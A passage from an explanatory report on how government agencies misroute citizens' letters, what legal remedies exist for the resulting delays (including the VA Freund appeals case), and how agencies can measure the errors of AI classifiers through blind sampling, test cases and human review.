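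French law treats an authority's silence as a decision. In principle, a request is accepted if the authority doesn't answer within two months, but there are so many exceptions, particularly for requests involving money, that silence often means refusal. The person can at least challenge a refusal by silence. An authority that receives a request meant for another must forward it. The period after which silence means refusal starts when the wrong authority receives the request, but the period after which it means acceptance starts only when the right one does. A misrouted request can therefore be refused by silence, but not accepted, before it reaches the right authority.

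US federal courts can order an agency to take an action it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", but only if the law requires that specific action. To decide whether a delay is unreasonable, judges commonly use factors from *TRAC*, a 1984 case. They consider whether the agency's timing follows a sensible rule, whether Congress set a timetable, whether health or welfare is at stake, how badly the delay hurts people, and what other work the agency would have to put off. They can find a delay unreasonable without finding that the agency acted in bad faith.

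Many claimants lose on the point about other work, because judges don't like to move one person ahead of everyone else in a queue. Someone whose claim was misrouted has a good answer, since she is only asking for the place she would have had. But she can give it only if she knows that her claim left the queue.

Canada's Federal Court asks whether a delay is longer than the process seems to require, whether the applicant caused it, and whether the department has a satisfactory explanation. In England, the High Court can order a decision or declare a delay unlawful. In 2015, it declared delays unlawful in the cases of two disabled people who had waited 13 and 10 months for DWP to decide their benefit claims.

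| Country | When she can sue | What she must know or show |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Usually after three months, or six for most social benefits | She applied, and nobody has decided |
| France | After two months, if silence means refusal | When the authority got her request, and what silence means for it |
| United States | No fixed wait | The law requires a specific action, and the delay is unreasonable |
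| Canada | No fixed wait | The department owes her a decision, and she has asked for it |
| England | No fixed wait | The delay is unlawful, and she has usually warned the agency first |

She can bring any of these suits without knowing that her letter was misrouted, so they work better for silent errors than an ordinary appeal does. She mainly needs a copy of what she sent, proof that it arrived, and some idea of when an answer is overdue. But if her sickness benefit claim spends 33 days in the pensions office, as the cleaner's did in the earlier example, the delay is too short for most of these remedies.

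They also depend on her having asked for something. Alpmann Schmidt's *Entscheidung des Monats* (2026), a German case note, explains that a claimant must first have applied to an authority, even for a measure the authority could take on its own initiative. The Canadian roofer whose recalculation was wrongly closed would fail this test, because his employer sent the corrected record and he never applied for a recalculation. A woman who tells a benefits office that she has moved house and has no food may not have made an application in the legal sense either.

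### Thousands of veterans' appeals closed without notice

The best-documented case of this kind concerns the VA's older appeals system. A veteran who disagreed with a decision got a written explanation. To continue the appeal, she had to send in a form within 60 days, or within a year of the original decision if that was later. Staff recorded the form in a database. A few days after the deadline, the database automatically closed every appeal that had no form on record, and the VA did not tell the veterans that their appeals had been closed.

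If staff failed to record a form, the software treated the veteran as having given up. According to Allen, in *Freund v. McDonough*, the VA itself listed late post, human error, and forms sent to the wrong VA office among the causes of delays in recording forms. VA OIG's *Review of Timeliness of the Appeals Process* had already warned in 2018 that some appeals were closing prematurely for this reason.

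J. Roni Freund, an Army veteran, appealed after the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) denied her claim for post-traumatic stress disorder. Her appeal form arrived on 13 March 2020, within the time limit, but the VA's database closed her appeal. She sued in June 2021 together with Mary Mathewson, the widow of a veteran whose appeal had closed in the same way. The VA reopened both appeals the next month and argued that the case was over.

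The VA also told the court that it was "proactively" finding other wrongly closed appeals. Under questioning, its lawyer conceded that the VA had no procedure solely for finding missed forms and had not researched how many people were affected. He still maintained that the "vast majority" of closures were correct. After the judges demanded figures, staff identified 5,456 appeals, closed between May 2017 and January 2022, that showed signs of a form. In 3,806 of them, or 70%, the veteran had filed it on time. That rate applies only to appeals that showed signs of a form, not to all closures.

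Freund and Mathewson could go to court without a decision to challenge. *Freund v. McDonough* (Dyk, 2024) explains that the government accepted that courts can order an agency to remove an obstacle to an appeal. But the VA could end any individual's lawsuit by reopening that person's file, which did nothing for people who didn't know their appeals had closed. Dyk's court let the case continue on behalf of the whole group, although the VA had objected that checking every file since 2003 would take at least "hundreds of thousands of work-hours".

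The two sides eventually settled. The U.S. Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims reported in *Freund v. Collins* (2026) that an automated search had found 28,258 closed appeals with signs of a form that might have arrived in time. Staff have 18 months to check these by hand, according to *Was Your VA Appeal Denied*, an article from MOAA, a military officers' association. The VA will also write to as many as 64,599 other claimants, who must request a review themselves, according to the California American Legion. Some of those letters will presumably go to old addresses or to people who have died. Freund died in 2022 and Mathewson in 2025, and relatives took over their cases.

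The court approved the settlement on 19 August 2026. Each reopened appeal will get the place in the queue that its original date would have given it, according to the court's order, reproduced in LAW.co's *Mark Freund v. Douglas A. Collins* (2026). One objector asked for back pay to include inflation and interest. The judges replied that this would probably have been unlawful, because the US government generally doesn't pay interest unless Congress has agreed to it. If a veteran gets $20,000 four years late and prices have risen by 3% a year, the money buys about $2,200 less than it would have if it had been paid on time.

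### Cheaper ways to find or fix the mistake

Most people can't wait five years for a court, and many will never consult a lawyer. The easiest precaution is to keep proof of receipt, such as a confirmation from an online portal, a postal receipt or a stamped copy. It establishes the date, though not which team has the letter. A dated receipt for the first application would have helped the veteran with prostate cancer show that the VA owed him more.

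A data access request might reveal how a letter was labelled. In the EU and Britain, people can ask an authority for the personal data it holds about them, and it must normally reply within a month. The sender can ask for any category, priority or flag attached to the letter and for a list of the teams that have handled it. But the UK Foreign Office and the Department for Work and Pensions delete data from their sorting tools, so the label may be gone by the time the sender suspects a mistake.

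A person who has missed a deadline can sometimes appeal late. The US Social Security Administration normally allows 60 days for an appeal but accepts a late one for "good cause". One example in its rules is a person who sent the request in good faith, and on time, to another government agency. The UK Department for Work and Pensions can accept a late request to reconsider a decision up to 13 months after making it. Such rules help someone whose objection went astray, but not someone whose original claim is still undecided. The US Tax Court is generally much stricter about late filing.

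An ombudsman can investigate even when there is no decision to review. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman looks for maladministration, which includes neglect and delay as well as unlawful conduct. A person normally has 12 months to complain after becoming aware of the problem, so the time limit doesn't run out before she learns of the error. The ombudsman can also demand internal records, which might show where her letter went.

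This route is slow because she normally has to finish the department's own complaints process and then ask an MP to refer the case. The ombudsman can then recommend an apology, a payment or a change in procedure, but cannot force the department to accept. Someone who needs rent money this week would do better to phone the agency, or to ask a local advice charity or her MP's office to phone for her.

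### Does routing need its own appeal?

Agencies can argue that nobody needs a separate appeal against routing, because putting a letter in the wrong queue doesn't change what a person is entitled to. DWP makes a similar argument when it marks appeals as not applicable to its letter scanner.

The agencies are often right about this. If the pensions office forwards the cleaner's claim within two days and the agency backdates her benefit, a hearing about the label would take far longer than correcting the error. Staff who had to defend each label would also have less time to answer letters. The reasoning in *Mathews* supports the agencies too, since back pay repairs most of the harm from a short delay.

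A later correction doesn't help much when the need is urgent. A late payment can't buy food when it's needed, which is why the court in *Goldberg* required a hearing before benefits were cut off. A later correction also doesn't help if a deadline passes while the letter is in the wrong queue. The Canadian roofer normally can't get his $300 after the time limit, so the sorting error has cost him money he was entitled to. And if software or a clerk closes the item, there may never be a later decision that could correct the mistake, as with Freund, who still had a right to have her appeal heard when nobody was going to hear it.

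Even in these cases, a formal appeal against the label would be too slow. A woman without food needs someone to read her letter today. It would help her more to find out how the agency classified the letter and to have a quick way to correct the label.

### An acknowledgement that names the category

An agency could send every writer a short message such as "We received your letter on 4 May and filed it as a change of address. If you wrote about something else or need urgent help, call this number." France already requires something similar. An authority must normally acknowledge a request, name the department handling it, and state when silence will count as an answer. If it doesn't, the time limit for challenging a refusal implied by silence generally doesn't apply to the person.

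The cost depends mostly on how the agency sends the message. Suppose it receives eight million letters a year, as the DWP does, and misroutes 2% of them, or 160,000. If a quarter of the people affected notice and reply, the agency can correct 40,000 errors.

| | By post at £1 each | By text at 5p each |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of messages | £8 million | £400,000 |
| Cost per corrected error | £200 | £10 |

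Some people will also reply when nothing is wrong. If 1% of those whose letters went to the right team do so, and each reply takes five minutes to handle, the replies will take about 6,500 hours, or roughly four full-time staff. The prices and shares are invented, but texts look affordable even if fewer people notice mistakes. The agency would still need to post some acknowledgements, because people who write on paper are among the least likely to have a mobile phone or read texts easily.

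If DWP's scanner flagged a letter about domestic abuse and the acknowledgement named that category, the abuser might read it. For sensitive subjects, the agency should use a neutral phrase in the acknowledgement and let trained staff choose how to contact the writer.

A right to correct the label should mean that a staff member promptly rereads the letter, without asking the sender to prove anything. European data protection law already lets people correct inaccurate personal data, which might include a label. But an agency could answer that "change of address" is accurate, even if incomplete, so a specific right to a second reading would be more useful. Some people will ask for a more urgent category than they need, which would lengthen the urgent queue, although staff could reject unfounded requests when they reread the letters.

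Agencies should also count a letter as on time if any part of government received it before the deadline. German law already does this for social benefits. If someone applies to the wrong benefits body, that body must forward the application without delay, and the application counts from the day it first arrived. The state then pays some money it would have kept if the deadline had been missed, but the person was owed that money. Stopping automatic notices in time, such as those the IRS sends, would be harder because a misfiled letter isn't on the right account.

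An agency should send a notice before its software closes an item. If the VA had told Freund by letter that it had no form from her and would close her appeal in 30 days, she could have sent a copy. Sending a letter before each closure would have cost the VA some money over the years, but checking 28,258 files by hand at half an hour each will take more than 14,000 hours, about nine years of work for one person.

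## How agencies can find errors that nobody reports

An acknowledgement that tells the sender how their message was categorized helps only if the sender notices the mistake and replies. An agency has to look for the other errors itself, and its usual checks miss them. Complaints come from people who know something went wrong, staff corrections depend on a caseworker noticing and recording an error, and reviews of flagged items leave out everything the software didn't flag.

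An agency that relies on these sources will think its classifier is far better than it is. If 1% of Universal Credit messages are urgent, DWP's model correctly flags about 16,000 a month and misses 4,060. If case managers then flag one in ten of the missed messages and one sender in 100 complains, DWP would know about fewer than 450 of the misses and would calculate a recall of 97% instead of the actual 79.7%.

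### Reading a random sample of unflagged messages

The basic remedy is to draw a random sample of unflagged messages and give them to people who can't see how the software classified them. In this example, 4,060 of the 1,896,000 unflagged messages are urgent, or one in 467.

If p is the share of unflagged messages that are urgent, the chance that a sample of n messages contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that has to fall to 5%:

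(1 − 0.00214)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 1,400

If readers find one urgent message that the model missed, they know that it misses some, but not how many. If they find none in 1,400 messages, the true rate could still be as high as 0.21%, or about 4,000 missed messages a month.

Estimating the rate takes many more readings. To get within a quarter of the true rate either way, 95% of the time, the agency needs:

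n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (0.25² × p) ≈ 28,700

Readers would find about 61 urgent messages in a sample of that size. Combined with the number of correct flags, this would put the model's recall between 76% and 84%. At a minute per message, the reading would take about 480 hours, or three months for one person. That seems a reasonable amount of work for a department that gets 24 million of these messages a year. If staff read the sample within a day or two, they could also help the 61 people.

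Commoner errors need smaller samples. An agency that misroutes 2% of its letters could estimate that rate just as precisely from about 3,000 letters.

The readers make mistakes too. If they wrongly mark one ordinary message in 1,000 as urgent, the sample will produce about 29 false finds on top of the 61 real ones, making the model's error rate look almost 50% higher than it is. A second person should therefore check every find. Urgent messages that the readers overlook make the error rate look lower than it is.

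Hiding the software's label from the people checking its work also matters. *AI Appeals Processor* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes a system that sorts Russian-language appeals from citizens into complaints, applications and proposals. On 1,500 test appeals, the model that the agency later used agreed with a panel of experts 78% of the time. Later, once the system was in use, operators checked a sample of its work with the assigned category in front of them and judged more than 95% of it correct. Beskorovainyi, who led development of the product, warns against comparing the two figures. The model had been retrained several times by then, and the appeals were different. But some of the gap may well come from operators accepting a category they would not have chosen themselves.

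### Reading more of the messages near the threshold

Missed messages tend to score just below the threshold, so staff can find more of them per hour by reading messages in that range than by reading elsewhere. *Not Your Typical Government Tipline* (Majumder, Li and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in software that sorts tips from the public for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

The table divides DWP's unflagged messages into three bands by score, again assuming that scores follow bell curves. The top band contains the messages that the lower threshold in the earlier example would have flagged.

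| Score | Unflagged messages | Urgent ones among them | Messages read | Urgent ones found, on average | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 123,000 | 2,060 | 3,800 | 64 | 32 |
| Middle | 783,000 | 1,886 | 9,300 | 22 | 84 |
| Lowest | 990,000 | 114 | 2,600 | 0.3 | 381 |
| **Total** | **1,896,000** | **4,060** | **15,700** | **86** | |

This gives the same precision as the simple random sample with a little over half the reading. But the agency must weight the results, because readers saw one message in 32 from the top band and one in 381 from the bottom. Each band's weight is the number of messages in it divided by the number read. If readers find 64 missed messages in the top band, 22 in the middle and none in the bottom, the estimate is 64 × 32 + 22 × 84, or about 3,900 missed messages a month. Treating the 15,700 messages read as an ordinary random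 sample would give about 10,400.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used the same kind of weighting to study 1,200 questions that MPs asked the prime minister. Questions about the running of government made up 17.4% of all questions but only 5% of the sample, so each sampled question on that topic counted about three and a half times.

The 2,600 readings in the lowest band will probably find nothing, but they are the only way to find urgent messages that the model scores close to zero. A message such as "you won't have to deal with me much longer" could score that low because it contains none of the usual keywords. If the model misses many messages like that, skipping the lowest band would leave them undetected. The weighted estimate is right on average however badly the scores predict urgency, although bad scores make it less precise. The agency could therefore use a newer, better model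 to choose the bands without having to assume that its scores are accurate.

### Planted letters, second readers and old cases

Random sampling is impractical for very rare categories. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tests eleven language models using a five-level urgency scale from American police control rooms. It cites research that put fewer than one call in 10,000 in the most urgent level. A random sample would need at least 30,000 calls for a 95% chance of including even one such call.

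An agency can plant test cases. For example, a benefits office could post invented letters from dummy claimants and record where each one ends up. This tests every step, including the scanner and the caseworker. The office can also send the same message in ten people's handwriting, or in Welsh and English, and see which versions are misrouted. But planted letters only reveal problems that somebody thought to test for. Like the synthetic letters that DWP used to test its scanner, they may also be clearer than real ones, and routing a few of them correctly is weak evidence that the system rarely makes mistakes.

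Test cases can still reveal a lot. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how a provincial agency, Supply Ontario, tested software that writes up doctors' appointments. It gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings. All 20 vendors it later approved had made mistakes. Software from 12 of them recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and software from 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Supply Ontario found these errors, but accuracy made up only 4% of a bidder's score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario. A bidder could score zero for accuracy and still be approved.

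Having two people read the same sample separately helps to estimate what readers overlook. Suppose one finds 40 urgent messages, the other finds 30, and 24 of these are the same:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The two readers have found 46 between them, so about four are still undetected. The formula assumes that what one reader misses doesn't depend on what the other misses. If some messages are so subtle that both readers are likely to miss them, the estimate will be too low.

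Agencies can also start from known harm and work backwards. When a claimant dies, wins an appeal or proves that a letter arrived months ago, staff can look up how the software first classified the claimant's correspondence. This finds the errors that mattered most, but it gives no error rate and misses people whose harm nobody noticed. It also depends on records that some agencies delete, as the UK Foreign Office does after 60 days. Beskorovainyi's team logged every field before and after an operator handled it, and he considers this the team's most useful engineering decision. Software can also search old records for contradictions. The VA used this method to find appeals that had been closed despite signs of a form on file.

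To compare error rates by language or handwriting, an agency needs separate samples. If one Universal Credit message in 50 comes from someone with little English, a random sample of 28,700 unflagged messages will include about 570 of theirs. At the average rate, only one of those would be a missed urgent message, so the sample could easily fail to show that the model missed three times as many of their messages. An agency may not know a writer's first language, but it can see whether a letter is handwritten, how long it is and what language it is in.

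Few agencies seem to make such comparisons. Beskorovainyi did not check whether errors varied by region, group or writing style, and says any agency using such a system should. In Ontario, a vendor tested its face-matching software for government services on 214 people, a group it described in its own report as "too small". The auditor found that the responsible ministry had not challenged this and had no plan to monitor bias after the launch.

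### How well language models sort real messages

The EPA study is one of the most detailed tests on real mail from the public. The agency's Civil and Criminal Divisions both handle tips about pollution. Fixed rules based on the boxes people tick on a web form send 84% of tips to the Criminal Division, although only 19% belong there. Majumder and colleagues trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on what people had written. It first discards tips that aren't the EPA's responsibility, then assigns the rest to a division. They had 19,109 tips and held some back for testing.

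| | Existing rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| All tips handled correctly | 31.8% | 82.4% |
| Criminal matters sent to the Criminal Division | 98.5% | 79.2% |
| Tips in the Criminal Division that belong there | 22.5% | 70.5% |

The model more than doubled overall accuracy, but it was worse than the old rules at routing criminal tips, the rarest and most serious category. The EPA gets about 1,000 criminal tips a year, so the model would initially send nearly 200 more of them to the wrong place. Most would go to the Civil Division, where an officer can redirect them, but the model would discard about ten a year before anyone read them. The old rules caught nearly every criminal tip only because they sent almost everything to the same division.

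The EPA could avoid this loss by lowering the model's threshold. The model could then match the old rules' 98.5%, and 41.7% of the tips in the Criminal Division would belong there, nearly twice the current share.

Yorke's study of questions to the prime minister shows a different problem. She used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort the questions into 21 topics, with eight reasonable setups that differed in details such as the examples in the instructions. Accuracy against human labels ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels from different setups. One MP had asked for help for women facing domestic violence because a local refuge was running out of money. Five setups put this under law and crime, as the human coders had, and three put it under social welfare. In an agency that sorted letters this way, a small change to the instructions could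 send a woman's letter to a different team with little change in measured accuracy.

GPT-4o changed its label for 5.4% of questions at least once in five runs, even with the same setup. The same letter sent twice could therefore go to two different places.

Both models are now well behind the best available, so an agency buying a system today could expect better accuracy. But nearly half of the errors in Beskorovainyi's test were confusions between complaints and applications, which overlap in Russian law. Someone who reports a broken lift and asks for a repair has arguably written both. A stronger model can't resolve that overlap, but an agency could allow two labels per letter.

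Cases with a long history are even harder. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) tested language models on records from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The models could trace themes through a family's case, but could not correctly identify the notes relevant to the goals agreed for the family, especially in complex cases.

### Sending uncertain items to a person

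Many agencies plan to let software handle the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to staff. The result depends on coverage, which is the share of items the software handles alone, and the error rate, which is the share of those items it gets wrong. Raising coverage saves staff time but usually raises the error rate, because the software classifies the added items with lower confidence.

The EPA filter shows how steep this trade-off can be. It scores each tip by how likely the tip is to concern the EPA, and staff never see tips that score below a threshold. I calculated the figures in the table from the study's published rates, for about 5,240 tips a year.

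| Threshold | Tips discarded unread (coverage) | Relevant tips among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1,021 (19%) | 8 | 0.8% |
| 0.53 | 1,211 (23%) | 40 | 3% |
| 0.86 | 1,425 (27%) | 101 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 2,072 (40%) | 565 | 27% |

The study's main results use a threshold of 0.86, which gives the best balance of precision and recall. Raising the threshold from 0.14 to 0.86 saves staff from reading 404 tips, but 93 of those, nearly one in four, are relevant. The researchers calculate that 0.14 would be better if missing a relevant tip is 20 times as bad as reading an irrelevant one.

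A review of 159 wrongly discarded tips found that most were conspiracy theories, incoherent messages or complaints that weren't really for the EPA. Thirteen were genuine criminal matters, including whistleblower complaints, and another 12 looked worth acting on. The real loss is therefore smaller than it looks in the table, but an agency shouldn't throw away a whistleblower's tip unread, so I would choose the lower threshold.

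The method also needs scores that are lower when the software is wrong. Yorke tried a rule that sent every label with a score below 0.99 to a person. With her default setup, the rule picked out 36% of the questions, and accuracy on the rest was 83.6%, compared with 69.6% overall. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the same rule picked out only 0.9%, and accuracy on the rest was no better than before. Yorke points out that this second score may come from a point before the model had settled on its answer, so it may not measure confidence in that answer. An agency that began asking the model to write out its reasoning but kept the same threshold could accidentally lose nearly all of its human review.

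Asking the model how sure it is has problems as well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the stated confidence of 15 leading models was well calibrated. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a baseline for calibrated random guessing. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, and most of all on hard tasks. This is a particular problem for a mailroom, because the hard letters are the ones that need a person to read them.

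The same confidence score may also correspond to different error rates in different languages. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which language models' confidence was less reliable outside English, particularly in languages with little training data. If a model is overconfident in Somali, a threshold that works for English letters will send too few Somali letters to staff. The agency should check the error rate among letters scoring above the threshold separately for each common language.

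Another option is to run several setups and have a person review every item on which they disagree. In Yorke's data, this would have flagged 291 questions. But of the 908 on which all eight setups agreed, 191 had a different label from the human coders. Some of those may be the coders' mistakes, but the setups all used the same model and could easily make the same errors. Whichever method an agency uses, it still needs to sample the items that the method doesn't flag.

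### When do reviewers catch mistakes?

Sending an item to a person helps only if that person can disagree with the software. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs in social services* with 125 non-profit caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about food assistance. A control group of 31 worked without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion, which the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong.

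| Suggestion | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 38% |
| Right | 73% |
| Wrong | 18.5% |

The table covers the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion, and these were harder than average. A wrong suggestion halved the caseworkers' accuracy. On easy questions, which most people in the control group got right, it cut accuracy by about two thirds. The caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04.

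On these figures, suggestions would improve average accuracy if more than about 36% of them were right. Suggestions can therefore help staff overall and still make the software's mistakes harder to catch. An agency that measured only the overall improvement would not notice that its reviewers were correcting half as many of the software's errors as they would have avoided by working alone.

Not every study finds automation bias, the tendency to trust software too much. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies with evidence of it and four without. All four studies without such evidence had experts doing a task from their own work. Five of the other nine used paid online participants with no stake in the task, who may have wanted to finish quickly. Among the nine, the evidence was much weaker in the studies where experts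 did realistic tasks.

The Los Angeles caseworkers followed wrong advice although they had an average of four years' experience. However, they said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work, and 37% failed an attention check. They might have done better with a real client in front of them. But a caseworker with 100 messages to clear may be no more attentive than someone filling in a survey.

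Knowledge and training seem to help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that when AI gave wrong advice on easy identification tasks, cadets at West Point, the US military academy, had an 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for members of the public. Effort matters too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work.

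Agencies often make it harder for staff to disagree with a tool than to agree with it. In some cases, British visa officers needed a manager's approval to go against a colour rating. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a tool that recommends decisions to caseworkers. Its entry in a public register stresses that a person has the final say. A participant in the study objected that the entry could not show the conditions in which people decide, such as time pressure or having to justify any disagreement to quality staff.

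*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several remedies. Staff can record their own judgment before they see the software's recommendation, and give reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Managers can keep workloads low enough for staff to think, and audit a sample of the cases in which staff agreed with the software.

Hiding the model's label from reviewers on a sample of emails would give an agency a blind test with almost no extra work. Staff at the UK Foreign Office already review about 30,500 emails a month. If the office hid the label on one in 20, it would get about 1,500 independent judgments a month, enough to measure the accuracy of its main category model to within about 2.5 percentage points. Reviewers would also stay in practice at sorting emails themselves.

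### What agencies measure and publish

Official guidance requires little of this. Yorke also analysed 37 British and EU documents on checking government AI. The documents say agencies or their suppliers should test systems, but mostly let them choose the measures and pass marks. In one British framework's example, a system passes if reviewers accept more than 80% of a sample of its outputs. A program that never flagged an urgent message would easily pass that test if such messages were rare.

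An agency can also raise its score by choosing what to test. When Yorke left out the questions on which her setups disagreed, the accuracy of her default setup rose from 69.6% to 79%, though no labels changed. Excluding "unclear" letters from a test would have the same effect, and those letters are the most likely to be misrouted. She proposes that organisations keep a short record of the exclusions and of any properties nobody has tested.

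Some agencies do part of this work. Canada's employment department has officers check a random selection of the claims its model would close, which is the right method, but it does not publish the results. The VA's inspector general, an outside auditor, sampled the mail that staff had set aside as unidentifiable and published an estimate of how much of it they could have identified. That estimate is the closest any of these agencies has come to a public count of its silent errors.

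DWP could produce such a count for its message model by adding two numbers to its public record each year: how many unflagged messages staff read without seeing the model's label, and how many of those were urgent.
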